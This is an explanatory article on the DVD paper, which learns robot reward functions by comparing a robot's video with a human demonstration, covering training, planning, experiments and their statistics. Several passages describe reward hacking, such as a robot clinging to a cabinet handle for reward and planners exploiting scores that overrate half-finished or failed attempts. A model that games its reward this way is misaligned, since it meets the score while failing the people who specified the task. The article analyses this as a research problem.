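# Learning robot reward functions from in-the-wild human videos: the DVD paper by Annie S. Chen, Suraj Nair and Chelsea Finn

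## Why a robot needs a learned reward, and what the paper set out to do

The Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD) is a neural network that scores how likely two videos are to show the same task. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) used that score to direct a robot arm in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*. One video shows a person doing the task, such as closing a drawer, and the other shows the robot's behaviour. The robot's reward rises with the score for the pair. Chen and colleagues, all at Stanford University, presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2021.

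### What a reward function has to do

A reward function is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour. A learning or planning algorithm then looks for actions that maximise the score. Writing a reward function is easy enough when a program can read the state of the world. In a simulator, the position of a drawer is a number, and "closed" can mean that the number is below a threshold. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, describe the usual reward as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open, so each new task needs its own reward function.

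A robot in a kitchen has a camera, but no built-in number that measures its success. The simulated robot in the DVD experiments received colour images of 180 by 120 pixels, or 64,800 values per frame, and no single value shows whether the drawer is shut. A hand-written rule for reward would first have to find the drawer in the picture, in any lighting and from any angle.

Even with perfect vision, the rule would be awkward to write. In a post about this work on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Nair gives the example of opening a cabinet. A reward given only when the door is open leaves a learning algorithm almost nothing to learn from, because random movement rarely opens it. The programmer therefore adds partial rewards for moving the gripper to the handle and grasping it, then more reward as the door swings open. If the reward for holding the handle is too large, the robot may score highest by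 holding it without opening the door. The same balance also has to work for cabinets with different handles and hinges. People could instead watch recordings and score them by hand, but Nair calls it "a daunting task" to do this at every time step for every job a robot might get.

The robot that clings to the handle is reward hacking, because it gets a high score without doing what the programmer intended. The wider problem is reward specification, which means designing a score that is high only when the robot does what a person wants. Learning the reward from data does not solve this problem, and Liang and colleagues cite tests in which learned rewards favoured robot behaviour that human judges rejected.

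In August 2021, a month after the DVD paper, Chen, Nair, Finn and six co-authors set out their view of task specification in the robotics section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report on large models that many applications can share. They define task specification as turning a person's description of a task into a quantitative measure of completion and progress, such as a reward function. This is difficult partly because the same description can mean different things to different people. For example, "make breakfast" means fried eggs, toast and orange juice to one user and idlis with sambar and filter coffee to another. The robot also needs to know which behaviours to avoid. A description can be a sentence, a goal image, a comparison between two attempts, a physical correction or a video of a person, and the report cites DVD for the video. It says that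 reliably turning such descriptions into rewards that carry over to new settings "remains an open problem".

Researchers call it zero-shot generalization when a model works, without extra training, on a task or in a scene that its training data left out. Nair gives the example of a home robot that sets the table and cannot go through lengthy retraining for every new dish or dining room. In the DVD paper, the reward is critical to this kind of generalization because a robot needs some measure of success to learn, to plan, or to know when to ask for help. A policy (the rule that picks the robot's actions) cannot learn in a new kitchen from a reward that fails there.

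### Little robot data, plenty of human video

In 2021 the best examples of broad generalization came from language and image recognition, where networks had learned from very large and varied datasets. Robotics had no comparable datasets. Chen and colleagues point out that it is hard to maintain data quality as collection grows, and to keep a robot safe without a person there to supervise it and reset the scene. In their own project, a small WidowX200 arm had to run unattended for about 75 hours to collect 79,500 video frames of how objects respond to its movements.

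Nair had tried another cheap source of supervision in a companion project, LOReL. He and his co-authors asked crowd workers to describe each robot video in a sentence, and trained a classifier to judge whether the change between two images fulfilled a written instruction. With the classifier as its reward, a real robot completed five tasks at a 66% success rate. The method worked with some rephrasings of its training instructions, but it did not generalize well to instructions for new tasks. Nair attributes DVD's use of human video to this shortage of variety, because people had already filmed themselves doing many different things in many places, and the footage costs researchers little.

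Such footage is hard to use because of domain shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The videos show human hands instead of a gripper, the rooms, camera angles and backgrounds differ from the robot's, and many clips are noisy. The actions differ too. The WidowX200 took three numbers at each step, two velocities and one position for its gripper, and a video of a person closing a door contains no such commands for a robot to copy. Some earlier researchers tracked the person's hand or the object and translated the track into robot motions with a mapping they designed themselves. Others trained networks to redraw human footage from the robot's perspective. Most of this work used small sets of human videos from surroundings much like the robot's.

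Chen and colleagues used the human videos only to learn the reward. They define the robot's version of task $i$ as a decision problem $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}^r, p^r, \mathcal{R}_i, T)$, which lists the possible images, the robot's possible actions, how the scene responds to them, the reward and the number of steps. The person's version, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}^h, p^h, \mathcal{R}_i, T)$, has different actions and responses but the same reward $\mathcal{R}_i$. Nobody observes $\mathcal{R}_i$ directly, so the aim is to learn a function $\mathcal{R}_\theta(s_{1:H}, d_i)$ that takes $H$ frames of robot behaviour and a demonstration video $d_i$ and approximates $\mathcal{R}_i(s_{1:H})$. The function needs several frames because some tasks can't be judged from a single image. For example, whether two objects have moved apart depends on where they started.

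The idea that the person and the robot share one reward is a fairly strong assumption. It holds if the robot's user wants exactly what the video shows, under some interpretation of the video. In practice, that interpretation comes from the labels on the training videos.

### Videos of people doing something to something

The labels came from the Something-Something V2 dataset. Goyal, Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, built the first version to teach neural networks simple physical facts, such as that unsupported objects fall. They judged online video largely unsuitable for this. They gave crowd workers a caption with gaps, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and asked them to act it out on camera, rather than following the usual procedure of collecting clips and then labelling them. The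 workers chose the objects and typed in the objects' names. The clips ran for two to six seconds.

The second version is about twice as large, with 220,847 clips under 174 labels from more than 1,300 people, according to Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* page (the DVD paper prints 220,837 clips). Five crowd actors had to agree that a clip matched its description before it was added to the dataset. Typical labels are "Pushing something from left to right", "Covering something with something" and "Tearing something into two pieces".

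"In-the-wild" in the DVD paper's title means video of people in ordinary, varied settings outside the robot's laboratory. Chen and colleagues mention YouTube as a vast source of such video, but they trained on clips recorded on request, each showing one short, labelled action. The people, rooms, cameras and objects vary widely across the clips. But because each clip shows only one action, DVD did not have to find, for example, the moment in a ten-minute cooking video when somebody closes a drawer.

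Goyal and colleagues observe that "opening" looks completely different for a door, a zipper, a bag and a mouth, and that the common element is parts moving aside to give way to what lies behind. A network that has to put all of these under one label must detect that common element, which is useful if the reward is to work on furniture that isn't in its training footage. But the label doesn't name the object. The dataset also records filled-in captions such as "Putting a cup onto a table", but Chen and colleagues defined their tasks by the labels with "something" in them. Clips of a person closing a drawer and closing a book therefore count as the same task, and the training doesn't teach the network to give a lower score to the right action on the wrong object.

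### Concept2Robot, and the two changes

A year before the DVD paper, Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020) had used a classifier of human videos as a robot's reward in *Concept2Robot*. They wanted a single policy that takes a written instruction and an image of the scene and returns a motion. Their classifier was trained on human clips and had one output for each of the 174 Something-Something labels. They fed it video of a simulated robot and used the score for the task's label as the reward. If the task was to close something, the robot received a higher reward when the classifier gave its motion a higher score for "closing something".

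Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to train one policy per task. In a second stage, they trained a single policy to imitate all the others. It learned to perform a large share of 78 manipulation tasks in simulation, without a hand-designed reward for any of them.

This reward has two limitations. The classifier's training data contained people but no robots, so a robot arm is always unfamiliar input. The classifier also has only 174 outputs, one per task, so it can't score any other task a user might want.

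DVD differs on both counts. Chen and colleagues add a modest number of labelled robot videos to the human ones, so the training data includes examples of a gripper and a hand doing the same thing. They also train the model to predict whether two videos show the same task, rather than to assign a video to one of 174 actions as Concept2Robot's classifier does, so DVD needs no list of actions. A user can film herself pushing a box to the left and use the unlabelled clip to specify the task, even if nobody had thought of that task when the model was trained. Whether the score is any good for such a task has to be tested by experiment.

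The two changes address different problems. The robot videos help with domain shift, and could in principle have been used to train a classifier like Concept2Robot's. The demonstration video allows for new tasks, because the user specifies a task with an example instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. An example is easier to give than a formula, but it also contains many details the user may not care about, such as the speed of the hand or the colour of the box, and nothing in the clip marks which of them are irrelevant.

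### The authors and their claims

Chen wrote the paper before she began her doctorate. Her CV lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Stanford, both finished in June 2021, and doctoral study under Finn from that September. Two related papers appeared in journals or conferences the same year. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Nam and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which a person indicates which states are worth exploring and the robot then collects data there by itself. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), with Chen as an equal first author, addresses spurious correlations. For example, a classifier may learn to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them and fail on a waterbird standing on land. The method trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the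 examples the first got wrong. Over four datasets, this closed 75% of the gap between standard training and a method that is given the groups in advance, measured by accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. Chen later held an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship (2024–2025), a grant for research on keeping very capable AI systems in line with human intentions, and her website now lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Finn has been on the Stanford faculty since 2019 and co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2024.

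Chen and colleagues claim that DVD generalizes zero-shot to unseen environments and unseen tasks. They also claim that the reward, combined with a planner that predicts video, lets a real WidowX200 robot carry out tasks in an unseen environment after a single human demonstration. They credit the human videos for this, and report that adding them raised task success by 15 to 20 percentage points over robot videos alone, even when the human videos showed unrelated tasks.

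Chen, Nair and Finn acknowledge the method's limits. Only the reward is meant to generalize. The planner still needs a model of how each scene responds to the robot's movements, and in the experiments they trained that model on footage of the test scene. The method also needs a task label for every human video and some labelled robot demonstrations. The tasks were coarse, like pushing a box or closing a door, with no fine manipulation.

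Throughout the paper, Chen, Nair and Finn justify the work by the goal of building general-purpose robots, which need a reward that works in new places. They do not discuss AI alignment, and their list of limitations omits the case in which the planner finds behaviour that DVD scores highly but the user did not want.

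## Training the video comparison and using it to choose actions

Chen and colleagues train a network on pairs of labelled videos to produce DVD's score. To choose actions using the score, they add a second network, which predicts what the robot's camera will show if the arm makes a given series of movements. They use human video only for the first network and train the second on footage of the robot moving at random, which needs no labels.

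### The training videos

The human videos come from up to 15 of the 174 classes in Something-Something V2, with 853 to 3,170 videos per class. In simulation, the robot data consists of 120 videos for each of three tasks: closing a drawer, pushing a cup away from the camera and turning a faucet to the right. Each robot task takes the label of a human class, so closing the drawer is labeled "closing something" and turning the faucet is labeled "moving something from left to right". The match can be loose, since the second label also covers a hand sliding a plate along a table, which would not be an acceptable substitute for turning a faucet.

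In the notes published with their code, Chen and colleagues say they generated the simulated demonstrations using a planner with access to the simulator's true reward. They call the results "very imperfect trajectories" and recommend scripting the arm's movements by hand if better ones are needed. So someone wrote a conventional reward function for the robot's training tasks. Outside a simulator, the labelled robot videos must come from another source, such as a person steering the arm.

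The paper's main text says that all the simulated robot videos come from the training environment, but its appendix says that half come from a version with the objects rearranged. If the appendix is right, the network was trained on some variation in layout, and a test scene with rearranged objects is less new to it than the main text implies.

### Same task or different task

Each training example is a triplet $(d_i, d_i', d_j)$ made up of an anchor video, a second video of the same task, and a third video of a different task. The network scores the anchor against each of the other two, and training pushes the score for $d_i'$ towards 1 and the score for $d_j$ towards 0.

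Two videos count as showing the "same task" if they have the same label, even if the people, rooms and objects in them differ. The non-matching video always shows a different task. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapt2Reward* that this leaves out failed attempts at the correct task.

Working with pairs also produces more training examples from the small amount of robot data. A classifier gets 120 labelled examples from 120 robot videos, while pairing those videos with the human videos of the same class gives between 102,360 and 380,400 same-task pairs, depending on the size of the class. The pairs are far from independent, since the same 120 robot videos recur in all of them, but training now matches each robot video with many different human versions of the task.

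Human videos greatly outnumber robot videos, so pairs containing one of each would be rare if videos were sampled uniformly. A network trained mostly on pairs of human videos could reach a low error without learning to compare a hand with a gripper. But when the robot plans, DVD always compares a human video with a robot video. Chen and colleagues therefore draw robot videos with probability 0.5 during training.

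For example, suppose the training data has human videos of six tasks and robot videos of three of them, and human videos are drawn equally often from each task.

- Half of the anchors are robot videos. Robot footage exists for all of their tasks, so the matching video is human half of the time. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of all same-task pairs.
- The other half of the anchors are human videos. Half of these show a task with robot footage, and in half of those cases the matching video is a robot video. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

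Of the same-task pairs, 37.5% contain a human video and a robot video, 37.5% contain two human videos, and 25% contain two robot videos. If the six tasks were still chosen equally often but every video within a task were equally likely to be selected, only about 4% to 11% of these pairs would contain both a human and a robot video.

The drawback is that robot videos are repeated much more often than human ones. In this example there are 360 robot videos and between 5,118 and 19,020 human ones, so the average robot video serves as the anchor 14 to 53 times as often as the average human video. A large network could memorize footage repeated this often, which is one reason to train only a small part of DVD on it.

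### The loss

The network's score, $\mathcal{R}_\theta$, is a number between 0 and 1, and the symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over triplets:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathcal{R}_\theta(d_i, d_i') + \log\left(1 - \mathcal{R}_\theta(d_i, d_j)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the network gives the matching pair 0.9 and the other pair 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 0.33. A network that has learned nothing and gives both pairs 0.5 has a loss of 1.39. If a network instead gives the matching pair 0.2 and the other pair 0.9, the loss is 3.91, so training penalizes confident mistakes much more than uncertainty.

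The equation in the paper is missing the minus sign at the front. This must be a misprint, because minimizing the equation as printed would train the network to give matching videos a score near 0 and unrelated videos a score near 1.

### A frozen encoder and a small comparison network

DVD has two parts. A video encoder turns each video into a list of numbers that describes its content. A much smaller comparison network takes the lists for two videos and returns the score:

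$$\mathcal{R}_\theta(d_i, d_j) = f_{\text{sim}}\left(f_{\text{enc}}(d_i), f_{\text{enc}}(d_j); \theta\right)$$

The encoder, $f_{\text{enc}}$, has the same architecture as the one in Concept2Robot, the earlier project that used an action classifier as a reward. DVD's encoder is pretrained on all of Something-Something V2. Chen and colleagues then freeze its weights and train only the comparison network, $f_{\text{sim}}$, on the triplets.

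The division makes sense given the data. Learning to tell actions apart in raw video takes many examples, and Something-Something V2 has 168,913 training clips, by Qualcomm's count. Judging whether two ready-made descriptions match is a smaller problem, and a few hundred robot videos may be enough to adapt that judgement to a gripper. Adjusting the whole network on so little robot footage would be risky. Yang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a small robot dataset can cause overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases what the network had learned.

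Freezing the encoder also has a drawback, because it learned only from human hands and never adapts to the look of a robot arm. If it gives two different robot movements nearly the same description, the comparison network can't recover the difference. The pretraining also included human videos of tasks that the comparison network never trains on, so the encoder may already have seen tasks that the experiments call "unseen".

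The DVD paper describes a pretrained encoder, and the published code includes a copy of one. Nair's post on the Stanford AI Lab blog says that he and his co-authors trained DVD "from scratch", but at most the comparison network was trained that way.

The sample training command in the code uses six human tasks and three robot tasks, as in the example above, but with 60 videos per robot task instead of 120. It sets a batch size of 24, a learning rate of 0.01 and an image size of 120 pixels, and it cuts the videos to random lengths of 20 to 40 frames. Varying the length probably makes the score depend less on the speed of movement.

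Later work suggests that a usable comparison can be trained without labelled robot videos. In *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks*, Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2023) kept the same kind of video encoder but trained a small network on top of it with human clips only. Training moves the descriptions of two clips closer together if they have the same label and further apart if they don't. The similarity of two videos is the cosine of the angle between their descriptions, so there is no separate comparison network. Chane-Sane and colleagues report that this similarity carries over to robot tasks, even though they used no robot videos to train it. DVD's training set is therefore one way to handle the difference between hands and grippers, but other ways may take less work.

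### Why the score covers a stretch of video

DVD scores a sequence of frames because a single frame isn't enough to identify many tasks, such as moving two objects apart. A frame showing a half-open drawer could come from a video of someone opening it or closing it, and only the frames before and after show which way the drawer is moving.

The human dataset suits this choice. Goyal and colleagues, who built its first version, worried that a network would guess the action from the object in one frame, the position of a hand or the shaking of the camera. So they asked crowd workers to film groups of similar actions, often with the same object. One group includes putting something behind something else and pretending to do so without leaving it there. Another ranges from poking something so lightly that it hardly moves to poking it so that it falls over. A network can tell these actions apart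 only by following the object through the clip.

In their own tests on 40 classes, a network that processed frames separately and averaged the results mislabelled 88.0% of the clips, while one that processed several frames together mislabelled 70.3%. Neither was pretrained. The networks also differed in other ways, so the gap isn't purely due to motion. The 70% error rate shows how hard the distinctions were for the networks of 2017.

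### From a score to an action

A trained DVD only evaluates behaviour, so Chen and colleagues choose the robot's actions with visual model predictive control, which predicts the video each possible series of actions would lead to and carries out one that looks good. Ebert, Finn and colleagues describe the general method in *Visual Foresight* (2018) in three stages. A robot first collects footage by making random movements. A network then learns from this footage to predict future images from the current image and a list of actions. Once the robot has a task, a planner uses the network to search for actions with a good predicted outcome.

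The planner needs a way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. One method is to measure the difference, pixel by pixel, between the predicted picture and a picture of the goal. Ebert and colleagues found that this leads the planner to move the arm to where it is in the goal picture and ignore the object, because the arm and its shadow take up more of the picture than a small object does. Their alternatives included a classifier that learns from a few example images of success and can disregard the arm. DVD also judges outcomes for the planner, but it compares whole videos, and its example of success can be a video of a person in another room.

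For the simulated robot, planning works as follows:

1. The planner takes the current camera image and generates 100 random action sequences.
2. The prediction network produces a video of the likely result of each sequence.
3. DVD scores each of the 100 videos against the human demonstration.
4. The robot carries out one of the five sequences with the highest scores, picked at random.

The robot goes through these steps three times in each trial, so it acts on three plans chosen from 300 predicted videos. The sample planning command in the code runs 100 trials, which adds up to 30,000 predicted videos for one task in one scene. The command also picks the human demonstration for the task at random from a set of three.

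The random choice among the top five comes from the paper's appendix, whereas in the main text the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score. The difference is probably small in practice, because both the prediction and the score contain errors, and the highest of 100 scores often belongs to a plan whose score is too high. Still, the simulated results don't measure how well the robot performs when it carries out the highest-scoring sequence it finds.

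This search is weaker than the one in *Visual Foresight*, which uses the cross-entropy method. In each round, the planner samples action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, predicts and scores their outcomes, and fits a new distribution to the best few. The next round samples from that new distribution, so the search concentrates on more promising movements. The planner discards any action outside a permitted range, because the prediction network is reliable only for movements like those in its training footage. After the last round, the robot performs only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from a new camera image.

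The simulated DVD robot skips the later rounds because the sample command sets the number of cross-entropy iterations to zero. It also carries out a whole sequence of movements before it plans again, so if the gripper misses the drawer handle early on, the robot can't correct the mistake until its next plan. For the real WidowX200 arm, Chen and colleagues used two rounds of the cross-entropy method. The simulated and real experiments differ in how many rounds of search the planner uses, as well as in the robot and the scene.

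### The video predictor and the data it needs

The prediction network is SV2P, which Babaeizadeh, Finn and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction*. It uses the recent frames and the planned action to build the next frame, mostly by moving pieces of the existing image, and repeats this for each later frame.

Predicting video is difficult because the same action can have several results. When an arm pushes a toy, the toy's movement depends on its weight, which the camera can't see. A network that makes a single prediction and is trained to minimize squared error on every pixel does best by predicting the average of all the possible pictures, which is blurry. SV2P avoids this by taking an extra set of random numbers as input, which stand for whatever the earlier frames don't reveal. Each draw of these numbers gives one possible future. During training, a helper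 network infers suitable values from the complete clip, including the frames that SV2P has to predict. In use, the future frames aren't available, so SV2P draws the values at random.

Babaeizadeh and colleagues tested the idea on clips of a shape that moves in one of eight random directions. An earlier network blurred the shape across all eight directions. SV2P usually showed it moving in one direction, although some samples still mixed several. Sharp predictions matter for DVD because a drawer in a blurred prediction looks neither open nor closed, which gives DVD little basis for a score.

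Using predicted video adds two sources of error. DVD learns from recorded videos but scores generated ones during planning, which adds a domain shift to the one between people and robots. A plan can also get a high score because the predictor happened to sample a favorable outcome, such as the drawer sliding shut after a light touch. When the robot fails, the cause may be the score, the prediction, or a set of 100 random action sequences that contained no good plan.

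SV2P also needs a lot of footage from the robot. The code's instructions call for 10,000 episodes of random movement for the simulated scenes, and the real arm had to run unattended for 75 hours. No one has to label this footage or demonstrate anything. The same predictor also works for every task in the scene, because it learns what the arm's movements do, not what a user wants. But collecting the footage takes days of robot time, while a human demonstration of a new task takes a few seconds to film.

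The reward doesn't depend on this planner. Chane-Sane and colleagues used no video prediction. They trained a policy to reproduce recorded robot movements when given the encoder's description of the recording. To carry out a human demonstration, their system finds the robot recordings most similar to it, averages their descriptions and gives the result to the policy. They tried DVD's score as one of the similarity measures for this lookup. Their robot is limited to movements like those in its recordings, whereas DVD's planner can try any sequence of actions whose outcome SV2P can predict.

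## What the experiments found

Most of the experiments in the DVD paper compare a reward whose comparison network was trained only on robot videos with one whose network was trained on both robot and human videos. Both versions use the same pretrained encoder, video predictor and planner, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding human videos in the last stage of training. Chen and colleagues tested the reward in new scenes, on new tasks and on a real robot arm.

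### New environments

The simulated robot works at a table with a drawer, a faucet, a coffee machine and a cup. In this experiment, the comparison network's training data includes robot videos of all three test tasks: closing the drawer, turning the faucet to the right and pushing the cup away from the camera. Only the scene changes, across four versions. The first is the training scene, the second has new colours, the third adds a new camera viewpoint, and the fourth also rearranges the objects. Each result comes from three sets of 100 trials per task.

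Adding human videos raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues plotted these results as bars without printing the values, but Chane-Sane and colleagues later reported DVD's success rates. They were 65.2% in the training scene, 62.3% with new colours, 53.8% with new colours and a new viewpoint, and 39.6% when the layout changed too. The layout change caused the largest drop, about 14 points.

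The reward may not explain all of the last drop in performance. In Chane-Sane and colleagues' tests, a random baseline also fell, from 25.6% in the training scene to 18.2% in the rearranged one. DVD's simulated planner can only choose among 100 random action sequences, so it does worse if fewer of them happen to work. However, according to both the DVD paper's appendix and Chane-Sane and colleagues, some robot videos came from a rearranged scene, so the comparison network had probably learned from more than one layout and still did poorly with another.

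These figures measure the whole system, including the video predictor and the search. When Chane-Sane and colleagues used DVD's score with their own controller, the average over the four scenes was 73.3%, compared with 55.2% for DVD's planner. So some of the failures in the original experiment probably came from prediction and planning.

### New tasks

In the second experiment, the robot stays in the training scene and has to do the same three tasks, but the robot videos show three other tasks. The human videos come from 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes of action. Yang and colleagues later ran a test of the same design, in which the robot videos showed opening the drawer, pushing the cup from right to left and poking the cup so lightly that it hardly moves.

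| Training videos for the comparison network | Average success | Gain over robot videos only |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20.4% | |
| Robot videos only | 32.7% | |
| Robot videos and 3 human tasks | 41.9% | 9.2 points |
| Robot videos and 6 human tasks | 44.1% | 11.4 points |
| Robot videos and 9 human tasks | 55.1% | 22.4 points |
| Robot videos and 12 human tasks | 46.0% | 13.3 points |

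Every version with human videos did better than the robot-only version. Nair's post on the Stanford AI Lab blog reports an improvement of more than 20% on unseen tasks, but only the version with nine human tasks gained that much. The other three versions with human videos gained between 9 and 13 points.

The drop from nine human tasks to twelve is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. Each average covers 900 trials, which gives a 95% margin of about ±3 points if the trials are independent. But repeated trials with one trained network don't show how much results vary between training runs. Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that the DVD results are averages over evaluation runs, whereas their own are averages over four separately trained models. The twelve-task network may therefore have done worse because of the extra human tasks or because its training run happened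 to go badly. The general improvement with more human videos is better supported, since DVD also improved in Yang and colleagues' rerun, from 19.0% with robot videos alone to 40.1% with nine human tasks.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The paper's results for the robot-only version and the version with twelve human tasks are:

| Task | Robot videos only | Robot videos and 12 human tasks |
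|---|---|---|
| Closing the drawer | 67.3% | 31.7% |
| Turning the faucet to the right | 1% | 49% |
| Pushing the cup away | about 30% | about 57% |

The robot closed the drawer less than half as often when its reward function was trained with videos of twelve human tasks as when it was trained without human videos. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, recommends running at least 100 trials of a task before drawing conclusions about that task. Each of DVD's success rates comes from 300 trials and has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points or less, so the drop is real for these two trained networks.

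But a robot can succeed often on one task without using the demonstration. If it closed the drawer in every trial, whatever the video showed, it would succeed in 100% of the drawer trials and none of the others, an average of 33% across the three tasks. The robot-only version averaged 32.7%, with most of its successes on the drawer and almost none on the faucet. It also pushed the cup away in about 30% of trials, but its reward still seems to have favoured movements towards the drawer even when the demonstration showed a different task.

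The version with twelve human tasks did worst on the drawer, at 31.7%, while the robot-only version did worst on the faucet, at 1%. The human videos raised the average from 32.7% to 46.0%, but this understates how much they helped if the aim is a reward that follows whatever demonstration a user provides.

### Other methods, and less robot footage

Chen and colleagues also compared DVD with Concept2Robot's reward, which came from an action classifier by Shao and colleagues. With this reward, the simulated robot tended to repeat the same behaviour whatever the task. It could still succeed at the one task that behaviour suited, so the average again makes the method look better at following instructions than it was.

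Concept2Robot may have done worse because the robot arm looked so unlike anything in the training clips that the classifier's scores depended more on how unfamiliar the image was than on what the arm did to the objects. But DVD differs from Concept2Robot in both its use of robot videos and its use of pairs, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The other main comparison was with behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns to copy the actions in recorded robot demonstrations. The policy also received a human video of the task, so in principle it could have matched its actions to the video, but it too repeated one behaviour across tasks. This kind of training doesn't explicitly score a policy on how well it matches the human video. If the policy can copy the recorded actions fairly well from the robot's camera image alone, training does little to make it use the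 video.

This second comparison, with behavioural cloning, is weaker evidence about DVD's reward. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests that change one component under fixed conditions from tests that compare whole systems, where the gain can't be attributed to a single part. Behavioural cloning has no reward, video predictor or search, so the cloned policy might have failed as much because it lacked the predictor's footage of each test scene as because it lacked a good reward.

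Chen and colleagues also trained DVD with only 20 robot demonstrations per task instead of 120, and it still benefited from the human videos. For three robot tasks, that is 60 robot videos, few enough for one person to record by steering the arm. Leaving out robot videos altogether hurts performance more. When Chane-Sane and colleagues ran DVD's code that way, it averaged 36.8% over the four scenes, compared with 55.2% when it had robot videos of the target tasks.

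### The real robot

The tests on the WidowX200 arm took place in an environment that the comparison network had not trained on, with one human demonstration to specify the task. Each method had 20 trials in each of two test conditions. The best version of DVD, which used human videos of six tasks, succeeded 13 times in one condition and 14 times in the other. The best results from robot-only training were 5 and 8 successes, respectively.

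With only 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points either way, according to Gao and colleagues. The table below applies two standard calculations for small samples to the DVD counts. The 95% Wilson intervals give the range of underlying success rates that fit each count. The p-values, from two-sided Fisher exact tests, give the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

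| Condition | With 6 human tasks | Robot videos only, at best | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 of 20 (43% to 82%) | 5 of 20 (11% to 47%) | 0.025 |
| Second | 14 of 20 (48% to 85%) | 8 of 20 (22% to 61%) | 0.11 |

Only the first difference passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and even that reading is generous, because the version with six human tasks was the best of four settings and stood out only after the trials. The more settings an experimenter tries, the more likely one of them is to do well by luck. A simple and rather strict correction multiplies each p-value by four, which gives 0.10 and 0.44.

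The robot succeeded more often with human videos in both conditions, though, and the combined results are stronger evidence than either alone. In total, it succeeded in 27 of 40 trials with human videos and 13 of 40 without them. A Fisher test on these totals gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.014 after multiplying by four. So human videos probably did help on the real robot. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and these trials can't show that six human tasks are a better choice than some other number.

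Small samples like these are normal in robotics. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether the comparison is statistically valid. Chen and colleagues at least report the number of trials, so readers can check the validity themselves.

The calculations above also assume that conditions such as lighting stayed the same while the methods were being tested. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report that one of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from one set of starting positions, but failed all eight trials from the same positions after the lab was reorganized. They advise researchers to alternate between policies within a single session, without telling the person who judges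 success which one is running.

### What "unseen" covers

In the DVD paper, an "unseen" task or environment is one that was missing from the comparison network's training data. Other parts of the system had already been exposed to the tasks and scenes used in the tests.

The encoder had been trained on human videos of all 174 actions in Something-Something V2, including "closing something", the label that covers closing the drawer. Even when that action was new to the comparison network, the network's input came from an encoder that had already learned to distinguish closing from the 173 other actions. Only the robot's version of the task was new to the encoder. Gao and colleagues warn that claims of generalization must account for overlap with the pretraining data, since even an "unseen cup" may resemble earlier examples. A stricter test of DVD would have excluded the target actions from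 the encoder's training too.

The video predictor had learned from random robot movements in each test environment, so it could already predict how the drawer in the rearranged scene would respond to a push when DVD began scoring plans there. A robot that had just arrived in a new kitchen could not make such predictions. The experiments therefore show that the reward can work in a scene it was not trained on, provided the robot has already moved around in that scene a lot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

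The human-video and robot-only versions use the same encoder and predictor, so these parts give neither version an unfair advantage. But the encoder learned from human video, so only the comparison network in the "robot-only" version learned from robots alone. The gain of about 20 points in new environments is therefore the benefit of training the comparison network on human videos too. The total benefit of human video could be larger, and measuring it would require a baseline whose encoder had never learned from human video.

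The same dataset can help twice, probably because a comparison network trained on a few hundred robot videos of three tasks can learn shortcuts that work only for those tasks, and the human videos make such shortcuts less useful. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the gains in their own reward model.

Chen and colleagues also list the coarseness of the tasks as a limitation of the method. Closing a drawer, for example, takes only a push in roughly the right direction. In simulation, an arm moving at random still completed its assigned task in about one trial in five.

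## Where the score departs from the task, and what later reward models changed

A success rate shows how often the robot did what the experimenter wanted, but not which other behaviour would have scored well. This matters because a planner picks whatever scores highest. To test whether a reward measures the intended task, researchers have to collect behaviour that resembles the task without fulfilling it and check that it scores low. Chen and colleagues give a few examples, including one from the real robot in which DVD scored a predicted video where the toy kitchen's door closed above one where it stayed open. But they don't report how often DVD ranked such pairs correctly, and later researchers found several kinds of behaviour that similar rewards overrate.

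### Failed attempts at the right task

Yang and colleagues argue that DVD's training teaches a model to tell tasks apart but not to tell success from failure, because it contains no failed attempts at the correct task. Such a model can distinguish closing a drawer from opening one, but still give a high score to a robot that pushes the drawer halfway or shuts it and then pulls it open again. Human videos don't help much, because the datasets rarely include failures. One of DVD's 15 human classes, poking something so lightly that it doesn't move, is close to a failed push, but none shows a failed attempt to close something.

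DVD's success rates in simulation don't establish that the robot completed the task either. The drawer started at a position of 0.07, and Chen and colleagues counted it as closed below 0.05, which may well leave it partly open. Their rule for the real robot was stricter and required the door to close completely.

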